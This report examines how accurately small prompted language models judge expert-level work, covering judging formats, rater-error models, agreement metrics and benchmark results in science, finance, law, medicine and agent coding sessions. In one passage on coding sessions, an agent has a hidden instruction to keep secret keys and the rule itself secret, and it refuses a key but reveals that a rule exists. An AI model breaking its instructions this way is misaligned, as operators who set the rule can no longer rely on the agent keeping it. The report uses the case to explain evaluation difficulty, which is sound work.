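# Failure modes of prompted small language models as expert-level evaluators

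## What is a prompted small judge, and how is its accuracy measured?

In this report, a judge is a language model that someone has asked to evaluate an output, usually one written by another language model. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to continue a passage, and that developers then tune to follow instructions. It can therefore read a question and an answer and return a mark. Developers use these marks to compare versions of a product, rank models on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and provide feedback when they train further models. Many developers use a small, inexpensive model as the judge and give it only written instructions. These small judges catch plain errors fairly well but are much less reliable when they must rank two good answers or apply a specialist's standard.

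*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its name, "LLM-as-a-judge", and much of its credibility. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues wrote 80 two-part questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding, and collected answers from six chatbots. They then asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to choose between pairs of answers, and gave the same choices to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human choice 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. This agreement was measured with the strongest model of its day, on questions that people ask a general-purpose chatbot, so it may not carry over to a small judge marking professional work.

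### What the judge sees and what it returns

Everything the judge knows about its task stands in the prompt. A short one might read:

> Below are a chemistry question and one answer to it. Score the answer from 1 (useless) to 10 (as good as a specialist's) for accuracy, completeness and clarity. Explain your score in two sentences, then write the number on a line of its own.

In pointwise judging, the prompt contains a question and one answer, the judge replies with a score, and a few lines of code extract the score from the reply. In pairwise judging, the prompt contains two answers to the same question, and the judge names the better one or declares a tie. In rubric-item judging, the prompt contains one answer and one criterion, and the judge replies yes or no to whether the answer meets the criterion. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical criterion for a task on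 titrating a mixture of two acids: the answer must put the pH at 9.05 ± 0.05 once both acids are neutralised. The answer's score is the share of criteria it meets, weighted by importance.

The choice between these formats depends partly on how much work each takes. Pairwise judging of every model against every other takes 45 comparisons per question for ten models and 780 for forty. Pointwise judging takes one call per answer, but Zheng and colleagues warned that it may miss subtle differences between two answers, and that absolute scores are likely to change when the judge model changes. Rubric-item judging replaces a vague question about quality with many narrow ones, which people have to write. For *ProfBench*, specialists wrote roughly 15 to 60 criteria for each task and spent 10 to 20 hours on it, including the time to mark three models' responses.

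Any of the formats can include a reference, which is a correct or exemplary answer for the judge to compare with. The judge may then only need to match a number or a phrase, whereas without a reference it has to know or work out a correct answer itself.

### "Small", "off-the-shelf" and "expert-level"

A language model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), a comparison of 16 small judges, sets the limit for a small model at 14 billion parameters, and this report uses the same limit. Commercial developers often don't disclose the size of their models, so "small" also covers the cheapest tier of a commercial family, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano.

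An off-the-shelf prompted judge is a model used as its developer released it, with instructions in the prompt and no training for the judging task. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for judges, separates prompted judges from fine-tuned judges (called trained judges here), whose weights have had further training on judgements, and from multi-agent judges, which combine several model calls. Prompted judges also differ in the prompts they use. With one prompt in *JudgeBench*, the judge only states which answer it prefers, while with another it writes its own answer before comparing the two it was given.

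People choose small judges mostly for the price. Laddha and colleagues calculate the total cost by multiplying the number of answers by the cost of one judgement, which is prompt length times input price plus reply length times output price. A small model lowers both prices, and a one-word verdict nearly eliminates the output cost. In *ProfBench*, marking half of the benchmark's 7,347 pairs of response and criterion cost $0.56 with GPT-4.1-nano, which replied with a single token (a word or piece of a word), and $41.46 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote close to a thousand tokens per verdict, most of them reasoning. Short replies from a small model also arrive faster. And since a small model can run on a single graphics processor, a hospital or law firm can judge confidential text without sending it to anyone.

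Control over the model is another reason. A provider can change or withdraw a hosted model at any time. During *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a study of twelve models marking school essays, the provider closed off access to one model before the work was finished. Anyone who has downloaded a model can keep using the same version.

In expert-level evaluation, the judge has to reproduce a specialist's standard. In *ProfBench*, that standard came from 38 people who held doctorates, MBAs or related degrees with work experience and averaged more than five years in their field. A layperson can tell that an answer about titration is fluent and well organised, but may not know whether 9.05 is the right pH, which matters more.

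### A simple model of how a judge errs

Educational measurement has about a century of research behind it on how human examiners differ, and most of its vocabulary carries over. Uto, Tsuruta and colleagues (2024), in *Item response theory model highlighting rating scale of a rubric*, who studied dentists marking students' interviews with patients, name three characteristics of a rater. Severity is a steady tendency to mark lower or higher than others do. Consistency is the degree to which a rater keeps to the same criteria from one examinee to the next. Range restriction is a reluctance to use the whole scale, so that the marks bunch together. With one addition, these give a rough equation for a judge's score:

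**score = offset + slope × true quality + weight × irrelevant features + random noise**

"True quality" means the score that qualified experts would settle on. A perfect judge would have an offset of zero, a slope of one, a weight of zero and no noise. The offset measures severity, and is negative for a harsh judge and positive for a lenient one. The slope measures compression. At a slope of 0.5, the judge scores an answer only one point higher when experts would score it two points higher. The weight measures how much the judge favours an answer because of something that should not count, such as its length (length preference) or its position in the prompt (position bias). The noise is inconsistency, where the same judge scores the same answer differently on another run.

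An invented example shows how the terms combine. Suppose experts would score two answers 8 and 9, and the judge's noise is drawn independently for each answer from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. With a slope of 1, the judge ranks the two correctly about 76% of the time. With a slope of 0.5, it does so only 64% of the time, because the expected gap between its scores is halved while the noise stays the same. If the judge also adds 0.2 points per hundred extra words and the weaker answer is 300 words longer, it ranks them correctly 47% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. But if the weaker answer deserved a 3 instead of an 8, this same judge would choose correctly more than 95% of the time. A judge can therefore look excellent when tested on easy comparisons and still be useless on close ones.

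The offset did not affect that calculation because it applies to both answers and cancels out. Pairwise judging therefore removes the effect of severity but introduces position effects. *DIAL* (2026), a method for correcting pairwise judges, models each verdict as the difference between the two answers' scores plus a judge-specific position term. Severity has its full effect in pointwise judging with a pass mark and in rubric-item judging, because a lenient judge passes answers that fall just below the mark.

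A judge's leniency depends on both its offset and its slope. A judge with an offset of 4 and a slope of 0.5 gives a 4-point answer 6 and a 10-point answer 9, so it is lenient towards weak work and harsh towards the best. Whether it is lenient overall depends on the mix of weak and strong answers it marks.

The equation is meant for explanation, but *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar one for real estimation. It assumes that each answer has a hidden human score, and that the judge's hidden score is a slope times the human one, plus weights times features such as length or tone. Judge and humans each have their own cut-offs for turning a hidden score into a visible grade, and a shift in the judge's cut-offs plays the role of the offset. By the paper's argument, a judge's preference for a feature is "irrelevant", and so counts as bias, only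 to the extent that it exceeds the experts' own. If experts prefer somewhat longer answers because these contain more, a judge that shares the preference to the same degree is not at fault, and removing it would move the judge further from the experts.

Human raters show these faults too. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings*, a study of human markers, describes how the order in which essays are marked can affect their marks. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal*, a review of staff appraisal in nursing, cautions that bunched scores may mean only that the people under review performed alike. Likewise, a narrow spread of scores for model outputs is evidence of compression only if experts see larger differences in the same answers.

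The equation is weakest at its last term, which treats the remaining error as random noise. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 small models, of 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, score 1,600 news summaries on four qualities. They fitted a many-facet Rasch model, a standard model of rater behaviour that accounts for the quality of each summary, the severity of each rater and the difficulty of each scale. The errors left over showed a pattern, which random noise would not. On whether a summary stayed true to its source article, 75% of the cases fell in the harder half for the models, against 51% for the human raters. On whether a summary hung together as a text, the figures were 35% and 57%. The models ran with random sampling switched off, so the leftover errors did not come from chance variation between runs.

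Part of what looks like noise is therefore error that recurs every time. Missing knowledge is the most obvious possible cause. The equation has no term for it, and the nearest equivalent is a slope close to zero for one kind of answer. For example, a judge that cannot recognise a wrong pH gives the right and wrong values the same score every time.

### Measuring a judge against experts

Every measure of a judge's accuracy compares its verdicts with human verdicts on the same items. The simplest is agreement, the share of items on which the two match, which depends on how ties are counted. Zheng and colleagues' figure of 85% agreement between GPT-4 and humans excludes ties. Agreement drops to 66% when ties count as a separate verdict and pairs on which GPT-4's verdict changed after the answers were swapped also count as ties.

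Suppose experts read 100 answers and accept 80. A judge accepts those 80 and also 15 of the 20 that the experts rejected. It agrees with the experts on 85 answers, only 5 more than a judge that accepts every answer without reading it.

Sensitivity is the share of acceptable answers that the judge accepts, here 80 of 80, or 100%. Specificity is the share of unacceptable answers that it rejects, here 5 of 20, or 25%. Specificity matters more when the judge is used to keep bad answers out.

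Cohen's kappa compresses the comparison into one figure by removing the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The calculation of chance agreement assumes that both raters accept and reject answers at their usual rates, regardless of what the answers say. The experts accept 80% and the judge 95%, so both would accept 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of the time and both would reject 0.20 × 0.05 = 1% of the time, for a chance agreement of 77%. Observed agreement is 85%, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77), or about 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Raw agreement also makes real judges look better than kappa does. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports that 85% agreement on Zheng and colleagues' questions corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Kappa also depends on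 how common each verdict is, so values from different sets of answers are not directly comparable, and no single threshold identifies a good judge.

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each verdict. A verdict's F1 is twice the number of correct uses, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the wrong uses and the missed ones. For "accept" this gives 160 / (160 + 15 + 0), or 0.91. For "reject" it gives 10 / (10 + 0 + 15), or 0.40. The average is about 0.66, and the 20 bad answers count as much toward it as the 80 good ones. In rubric-item judging the verdicts are "met" and "not met", and either may be the rarer. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses macro-F1 as its main measure because the responses under test failed more criteria than they met.

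The table compares the judge from the example with a judge that makes the same number of mistakes but distributes them differently, and with a judge that accepts everything.

| | Judge in the example | Stricter judge | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers accepted (of 80) | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| Bad answers accepted (of 20) | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Agreement | 85% | 85% | 80% |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 87.5% | 100% |
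| Specificity | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.44 |

Scores on a scale need a different measure, since a judge that gives 7 where the expert gave 8 is not simply wrong. The usual choice is a rank correlation, most often Spearman's. It replaces each score with its place in the order and measures how well the two orders match. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. Laddha and colleagues use it as their main measure for judges that score from 1 to 5. By design, it does not measure severity, which is how harshly a judge marks. If experts give four answers 6, 7, 8 and 9 and the judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the rank correlation is a perfect 1, even though the judge scored every answer four points lower. Ordinary correlation also misses differences in severity, and these can be large. The twelve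 judges in Sunkavalli's study, most of them bigger than the small judges discussed here, all correlated with human marks at between 0.47 and 0.56. On Brazilian school-leaving essays, marked out of 1,000, the harshest and the most lenient of them were 219 points apart.

How high a judge's score should be depends on how well experts agree with each other, which varies a good deal with the format. When two more specialists re-marked 1,127 of the yes-or-no items in *ProfBench*, agreement was nearly complete, at 0.912 on a version of kappa for more than two raters. Zheng and colleagues' graduate students, who chose between whole answers, agreed on 81% of the pairs where neither declared a tie. The clinical benchmark bases its pass mark on agreement among physicians. Three senior physicians judged the same criteria as the automated grader. The benchmark calculated each physician's macro-F1 against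 the judgments of the other two, with a fourth doctor settling any disagreements between those two. The grader passed if its score was at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if the margin of error around its score included their average.

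## Which judgements do small models make well, and which badly?

Small judges do best when the prompt contains the correct answer and they only have to mark a response right or wrong. Most of the evidence for this comes from Laddha and colleagues, who tested 16 off-the-shelf judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters from four model families: Meta's Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, and Microsoft's Phi-4. The best of them correctly judged almost 90% of answers. The same judges did much worse on other tasks.

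### Right or wrong, with the correct answer in the prompt

Two "student" models, one with 32 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, each answered 32,412 questions from eight public test sets, so every judge had 64,824 answers to mark. Three sets contain mathematics problems, from school arithmetic to competition level, and two contain multiple-choice science questions. The other three test general reasoning: picking the most likely continuation of an everyday scene (HellaSwag), working out what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande) and avoiding popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

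For each answer, the judge sees the question, the student's response and a reference. The reference is a worked solution for the mathematics problems and the correct option for the rest. The judge's instructions are to compare the final answers and ignore the student's reasoning. In one run the judge replies with a single word, and in another it can write up to 8,192 tokens before its verdict. The true verdict comes from an ordinary program that extracts the student's final answer and checks whether it equals the reference, counting equivalent forms such as (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 as equal.

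| Judge | Parameters | Accuracy, one-word verdict | Accuracy, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 67.92% | 76.37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 43.15% | 65.53% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 84.11% | 85.96% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | 79.76% | 81.77% |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 88.22% | 87.61% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 87.56% | 87.81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 77.45% | 86.62% |
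| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 86.79% | 83.70% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 89.51% | 87.93% |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 89.55% | 87.17% |

The students answered about 68% of the questions correctly, so a judge that always replied "Correct" would score about 68%. Phi-4 scores 89.55%, so it makes about a third as many errors as that judge. Qwen3-4B comes within two points of Phi-4 with less than a third of the parameters.

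The 1-billion-parameter Llama judges poorly. Its one-word verdicts are right 43% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin or accepting every answer. Reasoning raises its accuracy only to 65.5%, still below that of accepting every answer. Garbled replies explain little of this, because 94% of its one-word replies contain a readable verdict. It is also 5 to 8 points less accurate on the weaker student's answers, which are more often wrong, than on the stronger student's. For Qwen3-14B, the gap between the two students is less than one point.

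Phi-4, at the top of the table, judged 98% of the answers to school arithmetic problems correctly but only 80% of those on HellaSwag, which accounts for about three-fifths of its errors. Laddha and colleagues attribute this to the common sense that HellaSwag requires. That explanation is doubtful, because the judge is given the correct letter and only needs to check whether the student chose the same one.

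The scores suggest another cause. When allowed to reason first, six judges of 4 to 14 billion parameters all scored between 79.2% and 79.7% on HellaSwag. Six different models that each lacked some common sense would be unlikely to have such similar error rates. A fault in the program that supplies the true verdicts would produce this pattern, for instance if it sometimes read the wrong letter from a student's response. In that case, the best small judges are better than 89.55% suggests. Laddha and colleagues accept that the program may misread some answers, but they expect few such cases and mention only mathematical notation.

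Other failures clearly come from the judge itself. When giving one-word verdicts, Qwen2.5-7B was right on 97.5% of the school arithmetic answers but on only 60.8% of the answers to ARC-Easy, the easier of the two science sets. The students had answered 85% of those science questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have scored 85%. Accepting wrong answers can explain at most 15 points of Qwen2.5-7B's 39-point error, and the other 24 points or more must come from rejecting correct ones. Laddha and colleagues suspect that the Qwen 2.5 family's training leaned heavily on mathematics. Testing this judge on arithmetic alone would not have revealed how poorly it judged the science answers.

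### Scoring an answer with nothing to compare it to

The same 16 judges also gave scores from 1 to 5 in two tests where the prompt contained no correct answer. In the first, they scored 1,600 summaries of news articles for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, and Laddha and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings. In the second, the judges gave one overall score to each conversation that the student models produced from Zheng and colleagues' 80 two-part questions. This test has no human ratings, so Laddha and colleagues compared the judges' scores with those that two much larger models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-397B, gave to the same conversations with the same prompt.

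| Judge | Right or wrong (better of two runs) | Summaries: rank correlation with people | Conversations: rank correlation with large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 89.55% | 0.520 | 0.215 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.51% | 0.487 | 0.550 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning (14 billion) | 88.24% | 0.479 | 0.570 |
| Phi-4-mini | 88.22% | 0.375 | 0.073 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.81% | 0.430 | 0.431 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.79% | 0.293 | 0.050 |
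| Llama 3.2 1B | 65.53% | −0.013 | 0.074 |

Phi-4 is the best model at right-or-wrong verdicts but ranks ninth of 16 at scoring the conversations. Phi-4-mini trails it by little more than a point on right-or-wrong verdicts, yet its scores for the conversations are almost unrelated to those of the large models.

If both sets of scores were normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.52 would mean that the judge orders about 68% of randomly chosen pairs the same way as the standard. The figure is 57% for a correlation of 0.215 and 52% for 0.073. So even the judge with the best result here against human ratings gets nearly one pair in three wrong, and those pairs include many where one summary is much better than the other.

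Phi-4's ninth place on the conversation test is uncertain, because with 80 questions a correlation can easily move by 0.1 through chance, and Phi-4 is only 0.001 behind the judge in eighth place. The standard also matters, since Phi-4 came first on the summaries, where people set it, and ninth on the conversation test, where two large models did. The conversation test shows that Phi-4 orders answers differently from those two models, but not that people would disagree with it as much. Phi-4-Reasoning may have come first partly because, like the large models, it was trained in extended reasoning and marks in a similar way.

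The gap between judging correctness and scoring conversations is still too large to dismiss, and the most likely reason is the reference answer. The program that supplies the true verdicts uses only the reference and the student's final answer, without any understanding of science or English. A small model can judge correctness the same way, but it can't score a conversation this way.

The two tests differ in more than the reference, however. In one, the judge answers yes or no, and in the other it picks a point on a scale. Their standards also come from different sources. Laddha and colleagues describe judging without a reference as a harder task and leave it to future work. Their results therefore can't be used to measure how many points the reference adds, but they show that a high score with a reference is a poor guide to how well a judge will do without one. Across all 16 judges, right-or-wrong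 accuracy correlated at 0.84 with agreement on the summaries but at only 0.61 with agreement on the conversations.

### Criteria that specialists wrote

Professional work rarely has a single correct answer to put in the prompt. As a compromise, rubric-item judging gives the judge a specialist's criterion instead. Wang and colleagues tested this on 80 tasks, 20 each in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Specialists wrote each task as something they might give a junior colleague, to be answered with a report of several pages. They wrote the criteria without help from language models, and reviewers sent back 41% of the criteria for improvement at some stage. The specialists then marked reports by OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek's R1 against each criterion.

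One finance task is to write an investment memo on a fund that sells bonds to pay for vaccines. One criterion is that the memo must include the point that a breach of the fund's liquidity policy could harm its credit rating. The specialist who wrote the criterion needed expertise to know that this point belongs in the memo, but checking whether it is there takes much less. The judge has to find the point in a long text, recognise it in different words, and decide whether a vaguer statement is close enough.

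The judge in *ProfBench* receives the report and one criterion, but not the original task. Models that don't reason at length reply with a single token, yes or no. The table gives their macro-F1 on the half of the data that Wang and colleagues used for this comparison. Guessing would score about 50.

| Judge | Parameters | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 1 billion | 45.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | 66.2 |
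| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 73.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 75.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 76.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 77.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | unpublished | 67.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | unpublished | 76.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | unpublished | 76.3 |

Extra parameters improve scores much more in small models than in large ones. Going from 1 to 3 billion parameters adds 20 points, and going from 3 to 8 billion adds 7. Going from 8 to 70 billion adds only 2 to 3.5 points, depending on the 70-billion model, and the 405-billion model scores just 0.3 points above the better of these. OpenAI's models show a similar plateau. GPT-4.1-mini does as well as GPT-4.1, while GPT-4.1-nano is 8.5 points behind. Google's cheapest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, matches the larger Flash at 76.4, so the cheapest tier evidently includes models of very different ability.

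Smaller judges trail larger ones by more in some subjects than in others. Llama 3.1 8B is level with GPT-4.1 in chemistry (69.3 against 69.2) and less than a point behind in finance, but it trails by 5 points in physics and 9 in consulting. Chemistry is hard for all judges, large or small, and the best score, even counting judges that reason at length, is 70.2. Llama 3.1 8B also does better on criteria about finding a piece of information in the report (76.6) than on criteria about the report's reasoning (71.5), which make up 63% of the total.

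Macro-F1 also overstates how well the small judges perform, because it ignores bias towards particular models. Wang and colleagues rank judges by a stricter score, which subtracts a penalty when a judge errs in favour of one of the three models' reports more than another's. On this score, GPT-4.1-nano drops to 54.1 and Llama 3.1 8B to 63.1, while GPT-4.1-mini stays at 74.9. The stricter score matters more when a judge is used to compare models, because an error that favours one model can change the ranking.

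The labels leave plenty of room for scores above the plateau at 77, since the specialists agreed almost completely when they re-marked part of the data. Reasoning judges score slightly higher, up to 79.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is unclear why the other judges don't improve further. One reason may be that the judge never sees the task. Another possible reason is that specialists share an understanding of how strictly to read a criterion, which its wording doesn't convey.

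### How close is close enough?

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai et al., 2025) compared model judges with experts, and the experts with each other, on legal and financial questions. The benchmark has 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria, written by 182 professionals with law degrees, finance qualifications or at least six years of experience. For 101 of the tasks, two experts and three candidate judges independently decided which criteria the responses from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met.

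| Compared with the experts | Cohen's kappa | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

Claude Haiku 4.5, the cheapest tier of Anthropic's family, was the only one of the three judges that fell clearly short of the experts, and it was only about 0.05 behind on either measure. GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, and Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini as their judge because it cost less. This is a success for small judges if o4-mini counts as small because it is the low-priced member of OpenAI's reasoning series. But OpenAI hasn't published its size, and it reasons before it answers, so the result is little evidence of how well an 8-billion-parameter model that replies with one word would judge.

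GPT-4.1 had a similar macro-F1 in both studies, 76.3 in *ProfBench* and 80.2 in the law and finance study. It matched the experts in law and finance but fell far short of them in *ProfBench*, because the experts' kappa with each other was 0.589 in law and finance and 0.912 in *ProfBench*. If kappa and macro-F1 are related in *ProfBench* roughly as they are in the law and finance study, the best judge in *ProfBench* has a kappa of about 0.6, far below what two specialists achieve. A judge that is "as good as an expert" may therefore be excellent, or the experts may have read the criteria differently. A developer needs the kappa between experts to tell which.

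### Long reports and records of work

The reports in *ProfBench* are short, and the judge's whole prompt averages about 1,600 tokens. Agents, which are language models that carry out many steps on their own using tools, produce much more for a judge to read. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) includes an early test of judges on such material. Agents try to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers by writing all the code from scratch. For each paper, the researchers and one of its authors wrote a rubric that divides the job into hundreds of pass-or-fail requirements. A human expert needs tens of hours to mark a single attempt.

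To check their automated judge, Starace and colleagues built a second test, JudgeEval, from partial attempts at five papers that human experts had marked requirement by requirement. The judge receives the paper, the rubric and one requirement. Since the code often doesn't fit into the prompt, the judge ranks the files by relevance and then reads only the top ten. A weak judge can therefore make mistakes both in choosing the files and in reading them.

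GPT-4o-mini, then OpenAI's cheap general-purpose model, reached an F1 of 0.59, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. GPT-4o reached 0.73, the reasoning model o3-mini 0.83 and the much more expensive o1 0.84. Marking one paper cost $8 with GPT-4o-mini, $120 with GPT-4o, $66 with o3-mini and $830 with o1. GPT-4o-mini's low price was worth little because its verdicts were barely better than chance. A higher price did not always mean better accuracy either, since o3-mini beat GPT-4o at about half the cost. All these models are old by now, and the figures are mainly of historical interest.

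Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested current models in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* and found a more favourable result for small judges, at least on one of two tasks. They collected 2,458 pairs of an agent's output and a criterion. About two-thirds of the outputs are research reports, averaging 7,100 tokens. The rest are records of every message, command and result in a coding session, averaging 49,400 tokens. Two groups of annotators labelled each pair independently, agreed on 90% of them and then settled the rest. The annotators were trained and had university degrees but were not specialists in each report's subject, so the study compares the judges with careful readers rather than experts.

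The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. A judge that marked every criterion as met would score 50, the same as guessing, even on the coding sessions, which met 698 of their 843 criteria.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 89.3 | 75.0 |
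| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Human annotators | 94.5 | 90.5 |

When judging research reports, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scores within 7 points of the best judge and within 4 points of GPT-5.4. That is very good for its size, and much closer to the top than GPT-4o-mini came in JudgeEval. On coding sessions, it scores 18 points below GPT-5.4. People also found the coding sessions harder, although their scores are a little inflated because the final labels come from the same annotators.

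In the research reports, Qwen3.5-9B does best on criteria about format (91.7) and numbers (90.6) and worst on those about logic (83.9). In the coding sessions, its weakest category is rules, which covers whether the agent obeyed its instructions and the project's conventions. It scores 66.8 there, compared with 88.9 for GPT-5.4. In one example of why these criteria are hard, an agent has a hidden instruction never to reveal secret keys and never to mention this rule. When a user asks for a key, the agent refuses but explains that a rule forbids it. A judge that looks only at the refusal will wrongly conclude that the agent met the criterion of not disclosing its hidden instructions. To be sure that an agent kept a rule, a judge has to check every step where the agent might have broken it, and a coding session can have well over a hundred.

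Frontier models make such mistakes as well. Peng and colleagues read through the strongest judges' errors and found two common kinds: accepting partial evidence as if it satisfied the whole criterion, and adding demands that the criterion didn't contain. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 had few errors in common, with an average overlap of 16% on the reports and 21% on the coding sessions. If the criteria were unclear, the three judges would probably have erred on the same ones more often.

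### Marks on a scale in clinical work

Yes-or-no criteria are the easiest form of expert judging for a small model, but medical examiners often use scales instead. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) gathered thousands of physicians' scores from seven earlier studies and asked eight untrained judges to reproduce them from the published marking instructions. The five tasks include rating a list of possible diagnoses from 0 to 5, marking consultation notes out of 10 and marking diagnostic reasoning out of 19. A judge agrees with the physicians if its score is within one point of theirs on the 0-to-5 scale, or within 10% of the full range on the other scales.

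Five of the eight judges were open models, and four of these had between 8 and 12 billion parameters. The open models' judgements were generally further from the physicians' than those of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The three large models weren't reliable either. The best of them matched the level of agreement between physicians on three of the five tasks but fell short on the other two, with 87% against the physicians' 92% in rating diagnoses for published teaching cases, and 84% against 95% in marking decisions about treatment.

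On the 19-point scale, two physicians agreed on 67% of the responses. Gemini agreed with them on 68%, but GPT-5 did so on only 30% and Claude on 28%. Qwen3-32B, an open model well above the size limit for a small judge but presumably far smaller than GPT-5 or Claude, reached 46%. GPT-5 marked these responses an average of 15 percentage points lower than the physicians did, and a judge that harsh will miss a 10-point window on most responses even if it ranks them all correctly. Qwen3-32B's higher agreement is therefore weak evidence that it understands diagnosis better than GPT-5, since a larger model won't necessarily match how generously a particular panel of physicians marks.

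Claude's harshness varied by task. It was the harshest of the three models on the teaching cases, where it gave an average score of 71% and the physicians gave 88%, but it scored emergency-department cases more generously than the physicians did. Adding a fixed number of points across all tasks therefore couldn't have corrected its scores. Buckley and colleagues responded by training their own judge on physicians' scores.

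### Size, model generation and task

Size largely explains the poor results of the smallest models. Models of about 1 billion parameters are useless or nearly so as judges in most of these tests. Within the Qwen 3 family, one-word accuracy in Laddha and colleagues' right-or-wrong test rises from 68% at 0.6 billion parameters to 84% at 1.7 billion and 88% at 4 billion, then gains only two more points up to 14 billion. In *ProfBench*, the gains also level off, but at a larger size, somewhere between 8 and 70 billion parameters. Performance seems to level off at larger sizes on harder tasks, although two curves are weak evidence for a general rule.

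On the coding sessions, larger models within one family score only slightly higher. Qwen3.5-27B is three times as large as Qwen3.5-9B and scores 2.4 points more. The 122-billion-parameter version scores another point higher, but it uses only about 10 billion of its parameters for any one token, so it isn't a clean test of size. All three score at least 14 points below GPT-5.4. OpenAI doesn't publish that model's size or how it was trained, so people outside the company can't tell whether size or training explains the gap.

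Two models of the same size can differ more in score than two models of very different sizes. In *ProfBench*, Llama 3.1 8B scores 73.2, while Nemotron Nano 8B, which NVIDIA made by training that model further, scores 59.3. This gap is larger than the one between Llama 3.1 8B and the 405-billion-parameter model. The further training evidently made the model worse at this kind of one-token judging. Llama 3.3 70B, however, scores 1.3 points higher than Llama 3.1 70B.

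The one-word verdicts in Laddha and colleagues' test give the cleanest evidence about model generation, because all the judges had the same prompt and none could reason first. Qwen3-8B scored 88.96%, Llama 3.1 8B 86.79% and Qwen2.5-7B 77.45%. The newer Qwen3-1.7B also beat Qwen2.5-7B, at a quarter of its size, though the older model caught up once both could reason. Peng and colleagues found a much larger gap on research reports, with 51.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 88.1 for Qwen3.5-9B, but it reflects both the newer model and its reasoning, and the comparison can't separate the two. Qwen3.5-9B had its reasoning mode switched on and could write up to 64,000 tokens, while Llama 3.1 8B has no such mode and had a limit of 4,000.

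The task matters at least as much as either. Several of these studies included Llama 3.1 8B, so we can compare one model's results across tasks. Because the studies use different measures, each result is best compared with the score a judge with no skill would get and the score of the best judge in the same test.

| Task for Llama 3.1 8B | Measure | Result | No skill | Best judge tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
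| Right or wrong, with the reference in the prompt | Accuracy | 86.8% | 68% | 89.6% |
| Specialists' criteria, short reports | Macro-F1 | 73.2 | about 50 | 79.2 |
| Scoring summaries, with the article in the prompt | Rank correlation | 0.29 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Criteria for coding sessions | Balanced accuracy | 61.7 | 50 | 89.4 |
| Criteria for long research reports | Balanced accuracy | 51.6 | 50 | 94.7 |
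| Scoring conversations | Rank correlation | 0.05 | 0 | 0.57 |

The same model is close to the best judge in the first row and no better than chance in the last two. It does well where the prompt tells it what to look for and the text is short. It does badly on long reports, even with a specific criterion, and on conversations, where it has no criterion or reference. Its result on the research reports is unusual, because nearly every other judge scored higher on them than on the coding sessions. A judge that gives almost the same verdict whatever it reads would also have a balanced accuracy close to 50, so the model may be doing that rather than misunderstanding the reports.

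None of these studies compares judgements of the same answers with and without the reference or the criterion while keeping the judge, the scale and the human standard the same. It is therefore uncertain how much of a small judge's success comes from its own knowledge and how much from copying what is in the prompt.

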